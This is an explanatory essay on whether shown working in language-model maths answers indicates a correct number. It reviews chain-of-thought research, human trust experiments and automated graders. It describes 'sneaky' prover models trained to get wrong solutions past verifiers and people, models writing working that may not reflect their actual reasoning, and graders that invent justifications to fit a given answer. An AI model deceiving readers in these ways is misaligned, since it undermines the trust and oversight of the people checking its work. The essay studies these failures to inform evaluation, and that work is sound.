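# Does visible arithmetic in a language model's answer show that its number is right?

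## What would visible working have to show for its number to be trusted?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short chunk of text. Developers train it on an enormous body of examples, adjusting the strengths of its internal connections until it predicts well. They don't program in the rules of long multiplication. ChatGPT and Claude both run on language models. When someone asks either one a question with a numerical answer, it usually writes a few lines of arithmetic before giving its conclusion.

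Those lines are the answer's visible working. People tend to take them as a reason to believe the result, and sometimes they are a good one. But "it shows its working" can mean several things, some of which have very little to do with whether the number is right.

### How models came to write out their sums

Early in this decade, language models were bad at school arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A mid-sized model solved 20.6% of the test problems when it was trained on written solutions, but only 5.2% when it was trained to give the final answer with no steps.

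A year later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Google got a similar effect without extra training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they put eight solved examples before the question, each with its steps written out in ordinary language, and large models copied the pattern. The researchers called these steps a chain of thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a gain of 16% to 47% on GSM8K and describes the method as standard since then.

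In control experiments, Wei and colleagues had the models write a row of dots, as long as the equation, in place of the steps. The models did about as well as they did with no working. Putting the chain of thought after the answer did no better than the baseline either. The steps helped when the models wrote them before the answer.

This has a theoretical explanation. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers before producing each token. A calculation in which each result depends on the previous one may need more sequential steps than the layers allow. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result on the next pass and continue from there. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that intermediate tokens extend what a transformer can compute, by an amount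 that depends on how many it writes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a matching result for calculations that must be done in sequence. In practice, writing out steps helps mostly with maths and symbolic puzzles. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers that found little gain, or even a loss, on questions of common sense and general knowledge.

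Developers have since begun training models to write out their steps before they answer, and they reward the models for right answers to checkable problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these models "reasoning systems".

In these systems, the chain of thought is now separate from the visible working. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a common layout, in which the reasoning sits between a pair of tags and the answer follows. The reader may never see the reasoning. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, offers only a summary of the raw reasoning. Anthropic's guide to the same feature in Claude, *Thinking*, describes a similar policy, in which a separate model writes the summary and the newest models omit even that by default.

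The guide gives two sample outputs for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In both, the model works through Euclid's algorithm before it answers and gets 21. One response then explains the algorithm again, while the other states the number in a single sentence. So a number given without working can still come from a full calculation, and the working shown in an answer can be a second write-up of a calculation the model has already finished.

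Models probably also show their working partly because readers like it. Chatbots rarely give an answer on its own, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, think this is likely because people prefer longer replies and developers train models on people's preferences. In their experiment, people relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. A model may therefore write out its sums because doing so helps it get the number or because people liked answers that looked that way, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

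### One clinic, six answers

Suppose a clinic books 48 appointments a day, 5 days a week, 50 weeks a year, and patients miss 15% of them. How many appointments do patients miss in a year? Here are six answers a model might give.

- A: 1,800, and nothing else.
- B: 48 × 5 = 240. 240 × 50 = 12,000. 15% of 12,000 is 1,800.
- C: 48 × 5 = 250. 250 × 50 = 12,500. 15% of 12,500 is 1,875.
- D: 48 × 5 = 240. 240 × 52 = 12,480. 15% of 12,480 is 1,872.
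- E: 48 × 5 = 240. 240 × 50 = 12,000. So patients miss about 2,400.
- F: 48 × 5 = 250. 250 × 50 = 12,000. 15% of 12,000 is 1,800.

The correct figure is 1,800, so A, B and F are right. A has no working, B has sound working, and F has two mistakes that happen to cancel. The other three are wrong, and each looks about as careful as B. C and D are off by only about 4%, which is too little for anyone to catch by asking whether the figure sounds plausible.

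### Five questions in one

At a glance, a reader can tell only whether an answer contains a calculation. This separates A from the rest, which doesn't help much here because A is right and three of the others are wrong.

Each sum in the working has to be right, and a pocket calculator can check that. It catches the slip in C and both slips in F. A current model is unlikely to get 48 × 5 wrong, but models have struggled with longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, on addition and found that they did badly as the numbers grew longer, mostly because they misaligned digits or carried wrongly. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday calculation, also found that errors were concentrated in calculation slips, and it warns that a coherent chain of thought can still end in a wrong figure. Cobbe and colleagues had the same problem in 2021 and used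 a calculator for the sums while the model wrote the rest.

*Do the inputs fit the question?* The arithmetic in D is correct, but it uses 52, the number of weeks in a year, when the clinic opens for only 50. Rechecking the multiplication won't reveal this error; someone has to reread the question. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), an evaluation of medical calculations, deliberately checks the inputs and the arithmetic separately. The language model that grades the arithmetic is instructed to assume that the formula, variables and units are correct, and to check only the computation.

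*Does the conclusion follow from the calculation?* In E, both sums are right and every input comes from the question. But 2,400 is 20% of 12,000, and the 15% never enters the working. The calculation stops one step short, and the final number comes from somewhere else. Drawing an arrow from each number to whatever uses it makes such a gap easy to spot. This check assumes that the last line before the conclusion is right. C therefore passes, since 15% of 12,500 is 1,875, and so does F, whose faults are in earlier lines.

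*Did the model rely on the calculation?* The visible working can't show this, even for B. The model may have reached 1,800 in a hidden chain of thought, or through internal steps it never put into words, and then written working to match. Working is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on to get its answer. Kim and colleagues likewise say that the explanation in a chatbot's reply gives grounds for believing the answer, but that the model may have got there some other way. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as a window on the model's behaviour, but said that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

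Here is how the six answers fare on everything except reliance:

| Answer | Final number | Is there a calculation? | Is each sum right? | Do the inputs fit? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800 (right) | no | – | – | – |
| B | 1,800 (right) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 1,875 (wrong) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| D | 1,872 (wrong) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| E | 2,400 (wrong) | yes | yes | yes | no |
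| F | 1,800 (right) | yes | no | yes | yes |

C and F have the same marks on every check, yet one's number is wrong and the other's is right. So a failed check counts against the working, but it doesn't show whether the number is right.

If an answer like B passes every check, and the check on its inputs covers the method as well as the figures (for example, that it multiplies where the question calls for multiplying), then the answer must be right, however the model produced it. Someone who has checked every line doesn't need to know whether the model relied on those lines. But most readers, most of the time, haven't checked the lines or can't, and trust them as a record of careful work. For them, it matters whether the model relied on the lines.

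Researchers draw similar distinctions, though their labels vary a lot. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the existing criteria into four: groundedness (the step agrees with the information in the question), validity (the step contains no error), coherence (whatever the step needs has already appeared) and utility (the step contributes to reaching the right answer). Their example of incoherence is a step that adds 42 to 16 when no earlier line explains the 42. A step can fail one criterion and pass another. They also found that researchers use "faithfulness" in two senses. Some mean that the text is consistent with the question and the earlier steps, and others mean that it accurately represents the model's internal process. D's multiplication by 52 is unfaithful in the first sense but may be faithful in the second. Grading schemes have begun to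 reflect such distinctions. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), for example, uses a rubric with separate marks, from 1 to 5, for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality.

### How much a sign is worth

Suppose a reader has time only for the glance. There is working, or there isn't. How much should that move them?

Doctors face the same problem with test results, and the arithmetic carries over. It runs on odds, which are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't. If 70% of a model's answers are right, the odds that any one of them is right are 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.33. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the rule for updating them:

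posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks for the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the share of right answers that show the sign, divided by the share of wrong answers that do. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of answers are right, and that working appears in 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The prior odds that an answer is right are 0.70 / 0.30, about 2.33, and the likelihood ratio for seeing working is 0.95 / 0.90, about 1.06. Their product is the posterior odds, about 2.46, so seeing working raises the probability that the answer is right from 70% to about 71%.

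A missing calculation is stronger evidence than a visible one. It occurs in 5% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5. This halves the odds that the answer is right to 1.17 and lowers the probability to about 54%.

Counting answers gives the same result. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. Working appears in 665 of the right ones and 270 of the wrong ones, so 665 of the 935 answers with working are right, or 71%. Of the 65 answers without working, 35 are right, or 54%. The absence of working is therefore more informative than its presence, but it is rare. More than nine in ten answers show working, which raises the chance that the number is right only from 70% to 71%.

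Showing working in more of the right answers would hardly help. Even if all of them showed it, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 / 0.90, because 90% of wrong answers show working too, and the reader's estimate could not rise above 72%. Habibzadeh's worked example is a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive in 72% of men who have the disease and 7% of men who don't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10.3. A sign that strong would raise the same reader's estimate from 70% to 96%.

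Any of the five questions can supply a sign, and each sign has its own ratio. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reader checks the sums, the inputs and the last step, and that 90% of right answers pass all three but only 10% of wrong ones do. Readers will miss some errors, and some right answers will fail the check, as F does, but the ratio is still 9, which raises the estimate from 70% to about 95%. For a reader to put much trust in the number, the working has to show something that wrong answers usually lack, and its presence alone isn't enough if wrong answers include working nearly as often as right ones.

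The model's overall accuracy matters too. If a model is right 95% of the time, a bare answer with the same ratio of 0.5 would still be right about 90% of the time, so a reader who threw out every bare answer would mostly discard correct ones. The likelihood ratio can also change with the setting. Habibzadeh points out that the measured accuracy of a medical test varies with the patients chosen for the study. He cites a review of 416 studies in which tests produced false alarms at a higher rate where the disease was more common. So a ratio measured on school word problems may not hold for questions about a clinic's appointment book.

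## Do people and automated graders trust an answer more when it shows working?

If working appears in nearly as many wrong answers as right ones, a reader who can't check it should give it little weight. Experiments with explanations suggest that people give it quite a lot, but few of those experiments used calculations, so applying their results to visible working takes some inference. Automated graders, the language models that judge other models' answers and steps, can often solve the problem themselves, but they tend to judge the working too leniently when the final number is correct.

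### What an explanation does to people's judgement

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 volunteers use ChatGPT on video calls in June 2024. Each volunteer thought aloud while answering three questions, one of general knowledge, one about health or law, and one in maths. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13, and in the other it gave no answer. The volunteers ended up agreeing with 33 of the 34 right answers and 9 of the 13 wrong ones. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer as with a right one.

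Many of the volunteers saw ChatGPT's explanations as a reason to trust it. One said that the more explanation it gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it". In a second round, the volunteers could send follow-ups such as "Explain step by step" or "I think you are wrong. Try again". The follow-ups changed the answer they submitted in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Their reasons for the rise included seeing the same answer several times and getting more information in general.

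One of the maths questions asks how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if Sue puts one grain on the first square and doubles the amount on each square after that. The answer for a board with *n* squares is 2^(*n* − 1), so miscounting the squares by one doubles or halves the result. ChatGPT started from a wrong board size. One volunteer judged its answer correct at first and saw the mistake only after checking sources. Answer D in the clinic example has the same kind of fault, because it does every multiplication correctly but uses the wrong number of weeks (52).

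Sixteen people are too few for measuring anything, so the team followed up with an experiment on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question they saw a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The reply was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without links to sources. Everyone saw all eight combinations once, which made Theta right exactly half the time, though nobody told the participants that. The researchers measured reliance by how often a person's final answer matched Theta's:

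| What the reply contained | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta's replies gave no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points if the answer was right and by about 5 if it was wrong. Explanations had a much larger effect on people's ratings of how well a reply justified its answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, these rose from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so people found wrong answers just as well justified as right ones. When the answer was wrong, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if it came without an explanation, but only 28% did if it came with one.

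Whether the extra trust does harm depends on how often the model is right. In this experiment, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations improve accuracy overall if the model is right more than about 30% of the time (4.6 divided by 15.6). This estimate assumes that people would react the same way to a better or worse system. It also rests on an unusual set of questions, because the researchers picked ones that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. This is probably why, when answers came without explanations, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. Explanations narrowed that difference but didn't reverse it.

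Sources did reverse this effect, raising participants' agreement with right answers and lowering their agreement with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link.

People also did better when an explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. As in answer E, the figures are fine but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Participants still agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong explanations without a contradiction. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so something else about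 those questions may explain part of the difference.

Of the three contradictions, only the Brazil example depends on arithmetic. The experiment used factual questions, so it is only indirect evidence about trust in calculations. Readers might trust a column of sums more than a paragraph of prose because it looks exact, or less because anyone with a calculator can check it.

### Longer answers and a stray equation

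Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied the effect of explanation length. They asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice questions from a range of academic subjects, and others were trivia. The model first picked an answer to each question, and the researchers then prompted it again to explain its choice.

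When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they judged a randomly chosen right answer more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own internal probabilities, which the participants never saw, were higher for the right answer between 75% and 78% of the time. The models therefore had some information about which answers were shaky, but their explanations didn't convey most of it.

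In a second experiment the explanations came in three lengths. For one of the models, GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest kind gave no reasons and only stated the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not. It was 54% for the long explanations and 57% for those with no reasons, and the statistical test favoured there being no real difference between the two. A plain "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases in which such wording matched the model's internal probabilities, people got better at spotting wrong answers.

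Most of these participants lacked the knowledge to judge what they were reading. On the multiple-choice questions, which they also answered themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model was on the same questions. The result probably applies to calculations that readers can't check, such as a drug dose worked out from an unfamiliar formula. It may apply less well to the calculation of the clinic's missed appointments, which most adults could check if they tried.

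An older experiment didn't involve AI but comes closer to mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about criminal records and job applications. He added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, that described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and the equation's symbols didn't correspond to anything in either abstract.

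On average the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher. The gain depended on the reader's training:

| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The equation swayed people who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as it swayed those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson thinks people were probably swayed because they lacked mathematical skill, but he didn't test that, and people with science degrees differ from others in more than their maths.

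Of these experiments with people, this one comes closest to testing whether adding mathematics raises approval. The gain was modest, at less than a quarter of the spread in people's scores. Some of it may have come from the extra sentence that contained the equation rather than from the symbols, because no version added an equally irrelevant sentence in plain words. People were also rating the quality of research and did not have to decide whether a number was right.

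### Checking maths against the clock

In 2024, OpenAI had people check an earlier generation of models' solutions to grade-school maths problems. In *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of llm outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get right answers can make its written solutions less legible, meaning harder to follow and check. According to OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they assessed such solutions as they did with less heavily optimised ones.

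The remedy was a game between models. A "prover" writes solutions, and a smaller "verifier" learns to predict which ones are correct. In its helpful role, the prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. As training went on, people under time pressure became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky ones.

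The sneaky solutions show directly that the way wrong maths is written can get it past a human reader. A model that had learned to fool another model also got better at fooling people. Ordinary chatbots aren't trained to fool a model, but they are trained on people's preferences, and a reader who prefers convincing-looking working pushes them in a similar direction. The experiment compared one way of writing a solution with another, so it doesn't show how people would have judged the same answers without the working.

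Models trained for legibility in this way also got fewer problems right than models trained purely for correctness. A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, proposes that one model solve the problem and a second "translator" model turn the finished solution into a form that is easier to check. The visible working in such a system would, by design, be a rewrite of the original solution.

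### Graders that know the answer

Suppose an automated grader has to mark the steps in answer F, where two slips cancel and the final figure of 1,800 is right. If the grader works out the problem and also gets 1,800, it may assume the steps are correct instead of checking them. That assumption is wrong for answer F, although most solutions that end in the right number do get there through correct steps. The same thing can happen when someone gives the grader the reference answer, as many evaluations do.

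In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three leading models solve, in numbered steps, 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Physicists and, separately, a pair of AI models marked whether each final answer was right and where the first false step came, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound throughout and 83 ended in a wrong answer. The other 24 were false-positive solutions, with the right final answer but an error in the working. Eight models then graded the solutions by deciding whether each contained an error.

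In one condition, the graders saw only the question and the solution. In another, they also saw the reference answer and were told that it was correct, but that a right answer doesn't imply sound reasoning. The researchers scored each grader by averaging the share of flawed solutions it flagged and the share of sound ones it passed, so a grader that flagged everything would score 50%. Seeing the reference answer raised the graders' average score from 64% to 80%.

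The graders got better at catching solutions with a wrong final answer, flagging 30 percentage points more of them. They showed no sign of improving on the 24 false-positive solutions, where they flagged about 8 points fewer. With so few cases, the plausible range runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so that drop may not be real.

A grader could skip the steps and flag a solution only when its final answer differs from the reference. It would catch all 83 solutions with wrong answers and miss all 24 false positives, which reach the right answer through flawed working. That is 78% of the 107 flawed solutions. It would also pass 100% of the sound solutions. The average of the two rates is 89%, well above what the panel achieved when it had the reference answer.

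The researchers then changed the reference answers but not the solutions. For each solution that ended in a wrong answer, they gave seven of the graders that same wrong answer as the certified correct one. The graders flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than with the true reference, and 39 points less often than with no reference. In 177 cases, a grader working without a reference had correctly identified the first error. When given the false reference, the graders passed 98 of those solutions as free of error.

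Graders also flagged sound solutions more often, by 58 points, when given a wrong reference answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they named a step in the middle of the working as the mistake, rather than only reporting that the conclusion disagreed with the reference, although the researchers had found no wrong step. Stronger graders were no less susceptible to a false reference. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions unaided and 19% when the false reference agreed with them.

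As Yeadon and colleagues point out, relying on an answer certified as correct is reasonable if the certification is reliable. However, they judged the official reference answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking would presumably have the same problem, because it would be checking the model's answer against its own wrong one.

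In 22 of the 24 false-positive solutions, however, the error didn't undermine the answer, because the model repaired it, the error was incidental, or the conclusion held anyway. A grader that missed these errors would therefore mostly have missed harmless ones. A grader without the answer can also still be useful. Claude Fable 5, the best of the panel, passed 96% of the sound solutions and 27% of the flawed ones, so a pass from it multiplies the odds that the working is sound by about 3.5. At the panel's average rates of 66% and 38%, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.7.

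### Flawed steps under a right answer

Nobody has to hand a grader the answer if the problem is easy enough for it to solve. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a test around this. They took school and competition maths problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the right final answer. They did it in four ways:

- removing a fact from the question, so that the solution uses information it was never given;
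- shuffling the order of the steps;
- deleting an essential step;
- replacing the solution with a circular one that assumes what it should derive.

Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, then graded the solutions from 0 to 3. The models had instructions, with worked examples, to deduct marks for faults like these, so any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

The models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded well when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. When the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, the older o1 caught only 25% of the flaws, GPT-5 caught 52%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, caught 83%. All nine had trouble with deleted steps.

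These graders had the right number, and they often gave full marks to a solution with a piece missing. The completeness of the working affected their marks less than it should have. The people in the explanation experiments, by contrast, trusted an answer more when there was more to read.

The researchers' analysis of the graders' written reasoning fits this. In many cases the model solved the problem first and then compared results. Sometimes it missed the flaw, and sometimes it noticed something odd and made up a justification for it. Written reasoning may not reflect what a model relied on, so the researchers also tested four models whose internal workings they could access. They took flawed solutions that had fooled the model and changed only the final answer, from *N* to *N* + 1. This flipped between 50% and 87% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Transplanting only the internal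 activity produced by the altered number, with the text unchanged, had a similar effect. The right answer was therefore one cause of the favourable verdict on the steps.

Sun and colleagues also gave the task to 195 people, using the easier problems. They solved 81% of the problems and caught 75% of the flaws in solutions with right answers, so grading was only slightly harder than solving. People did better than most of the models, but the comparison isn't quite even because the models also graded harder problems and did worse on those. Like the models, people were close to chance on the deleted steps. Perhaps they thought, as many teachers would, that a solution which skips a line is brief rather than wrong. None of the four kinds of damage involves an arithmetic error, so the test is good evidence of how models judge an argument but weak evidence of whether they would notice that 48 ×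 5 isn't 250.

One of the circular solutions used impressive language and got full marks from GPT-6 Astra. The problem was to find how many trucks Jeff has if he has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and a "Law of Categorical Consistency" and states that the number must be 20. GPT-6 Astra called the named principles unnecessary but credited the solution with sufficient mathematical reasoning. The verdict has some basis, because the solution mentions that 20 and its double make up the set of 60, which confirms the answer but doesn't derive it. Most of the models caught most of the circular solutions. All of these solutions had right answers, so the example can't show whether such language would win marks for a wrong one.

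Students produce false-positive solutions without anyone altering their work. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied nearly 21,000 student answers from Eedi, an online maths platform. One question asks for (−8) − (−5). A student might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3, and that the answer must be −3 because the numbers are negative. That answer is right, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8), which is 3.

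The researchers tested models on 61 answers of this kind. Two small models they had trained for the task separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly but caught fewer than 58% of the misconceptions behind right answers. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger general-purpose model, caught 84% when its prompt included a specific warning about such cases. Such cases are rare on the platform, so it would still raise about four false alarms for each one it found. Two Llama models caught about as many misconceptions but also flagged between a third and nearly half of the students whose reasoning was sound.

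A gap also appeared in competition maths written by models, where Gemini 3 Flash detected 93.5% of reasoning errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. The models had made these errors on their own, so this sample is a useful check on the other test, which used artificial damage. The gap of about ten points is far smaller than the one Sun and colleagues found for most models, so the size of the effect depends on the kind of flaw.

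### The validation gap

In all these cases the grader goes wrong because the final answer is right, or because the grader judges it to be right. Models can also miss a wrong sum that leads to a wrong answer, even when they can do the sum correctly. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traces how this happens in four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training.

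The researchers tested four models on very simple problems. In one example, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, and the solution states that 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. The models had to say whether the solution was valid. When an error appeared in only the sum or only the conclusion (for example, 5 + 8 = 16, but Jane has 13 apples), three of the models spotted it in most cases, and the fourth, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, did so in about 60%. When the same error appeared in both places, so that 5 + 8 = 16 and Jane had 16 apples, all four struggled, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to about 12%. Yet every model got the sum right every time when it had to complete the sum itself.

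The order of the model's computations explains this. The researchers looked for the parts of the transformer that each task relied on. In the lower and middle layers, they found components they called "consistency heads", which respond when the digits of the sum's written result match those in the conclusion. The models relied heavily on these heads to decide whether a solution was valid. The correct result of 5 + 8 becomes readable in the model's internal activity only in the higher layers, after the model has already compared the two written numbers.

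To test this account, the team copied the internal activity from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the correct sum was available, and added it at layer 1. Accuracy on the consistent errors rose by around 81 percentage points, and the model stayed about as good at catching mismatches. The model could already calculate the right number, and it caught the error once that number was available at an earlier layer.

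In the clinic example, this kind of checking would catch the error in answer E, where the conclusion contradicts the lines above it. It would miss the error in answer C, where the first line wrongly gives 48 × 5 as 250 and every later figure agrees with that. A reader who skims for contradictions would miss the same kind of error, as did the participants, who saw through Theta more often when its figures contradicted its answer.

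A grader that writes out its reasoning can avoid the problem by writing 5 + 8 = 13 and then comparing that with the 16 in the solution. The four models had to give their verdict at once, on sums of two single-digit numbers, so the result is weak evidence of how a large reasoning model would mark a longer calculation. The experiment did vary a sum, but every solution contained working, so it can't show whether adding working makes a wrong number more believable. The Theta experiment varied whether there was an explanation, but it used facts rather than sums. A study combining the two would show one group of people a wrong number on its own and another group the same number with its sums.

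## What does the presence or absence of a calculation say about correctness?

People trust an answer more when it comes with reasons. An obvious defence of that habit is that models do better at maths when they write out their steps. They do, but this doesn't settle the matter, because two different claims are easy to confuse:

- A model gets more questions right when it writes out its steps.
- Among the answers a model has already given, those with steps are more often right.

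A developer deciding how to run a model wants to know whether writing out steps makes it more accurate, while a reader with a finished answer wants to know whether answers that show steps are more likely to be right. Writing steps can improve accuracy even if answers with steps are wrong more often than answers without them. Similarly, medicine makes people healthier, even though people who take a lot of it are, on average, less healthy than people who take none.

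Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. Writing out steps raises its accuracy from 90% to 95% on the easy questions and from 30% to 60% on the hard ones, but it writes steps for only 100 easy questions and for 400 hard ones.

| Questions | Right with working | Right without working |
|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
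| 500 hard | 240 of 400 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 335 of 500 (67%) | 390 of 500 (78%) |

Writing out steps helps the model on both easy and hard questions, yet the answers that show steps are right less often overall. Difficulty is a confounder here, because it affects both whether the model writes steps and whether it gets the answer right. The model would get 775 questions right if it always wrote steps and 600 if it never did, so the developer should ask for them. But a reader who can't tell an easy question from a hard one should trust an answer slightly less when it shows steps.

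### The gain from writing steps

The largest model that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, solved 17.9% of the GSM8K word problems when the examples in its prompt showed only answers, and 56.9% when they also showed steps. On another set of multi-step problems, its accuracy rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. On problems that take a single operation, PaLM's accuracy stayed at 94.1%, and GPT-3 did slightly worse with steps than without.

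Small models didn't benefit from writing out their steps. A version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K when it did. The researchers noticed that small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

Arithmetic alone wasn't enough for the harder problems. LaMDA, another Google model, solved 6.5% of GSM8K with no steps, 5.4% when it wrote only an equation before its answer, and 14.3% with steps in ordinary language. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote that 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. It had taken 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and it also got the sum wrong, since 4 + 20 × 0.25 is 9. The right answer is also 9, so a calculator would have produced the correct number from a meaningless equation. When LaMDA explained the problem in words, it worked out 5 points for the second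 period and added them to the first 4. A bare equation did help on sets of simpler problems, where the equation follows easily from the question.

Wei and colleagues also read 100 of LaMDA's worked solutions to GSM8K problems, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. Nearly all the solutions with right answers were sound. The main text counts two that reached the answer by coincidence, and the appendix counts one. In one such case, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go to eat, and the question is how many are left. The model worked out that each group has 12 penguins and gave 12 as its answer without subtracting. Of the solutions with wrong answers, 46% were almost correct, with a fault such as a calculation slip or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence.

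All 100 of these solutions had working, so a reader couldn't use its presence to decide which ones to believe. LaMDA solved only 14.3% of the problems this way, so about six in seven of its worked solutions ended in a wrong number. Sound steps did distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. But the researchers knew which answers were right as they read, which may have made them more lenient with some solutions and harsher with others.

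### Taking the sums away from the model

Cobbe and colleagues annotated the solutions in GSM8K's training set so that a calculator could do the model's arithmetic. Each annotation repeats a calculation inside double angle brackets. Fixed rules and a trained model generated the annotations, which were rarely wrong but were often missing from lines that could have had them.

A model trained on these solutions learned to write the annotations itself. Whenever it wrote a well-formed one, the software evaluated the expression and put the result after the equals sign in place of the model's own number. If the software couldn't evaluate the expression, the model supplied the number itself. In the clinic example, the software would prevent the slip in answer C but not the wrong number of weeks in answer D.

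The model solved 20.6% of the test problems, even though this calculator did much of its arithmetic.

Wei and colleagues tried a similar repair on finished solutions. They ran each equation through a short program and carried the corrected results into the later lines. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.9% to 58.6%, correcting only about one in 25 of its wrong answers. Arithmetic errors matter most when a weak model can already choose the right calculations, so the repair helped LaMDA more on a set of easier problems, raising its score from 57.9% to 69.3%.

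Giving a model a calculator also makes correct arithmetic weaker evidence that the rest of the answer is right. A run of correct sums is some evidence of competence when the model does them itself, but a program will get them right whether or not the model understood the question. The same applies to a chatbot that can write and run code, since the figure in its answer may come from a program that the answer may not show.

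### How much current models gain

To measure how much writing out steps helps a model, researchers need answers without steps for comparison, and these are surprisingly hard to get from current models. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. In one of their own examples, they asked a Qwen model for only the final answer to a question about dividing 10 by 2/3, and it wrote 84 tokens, starting with the rule for dividing by a fraction.

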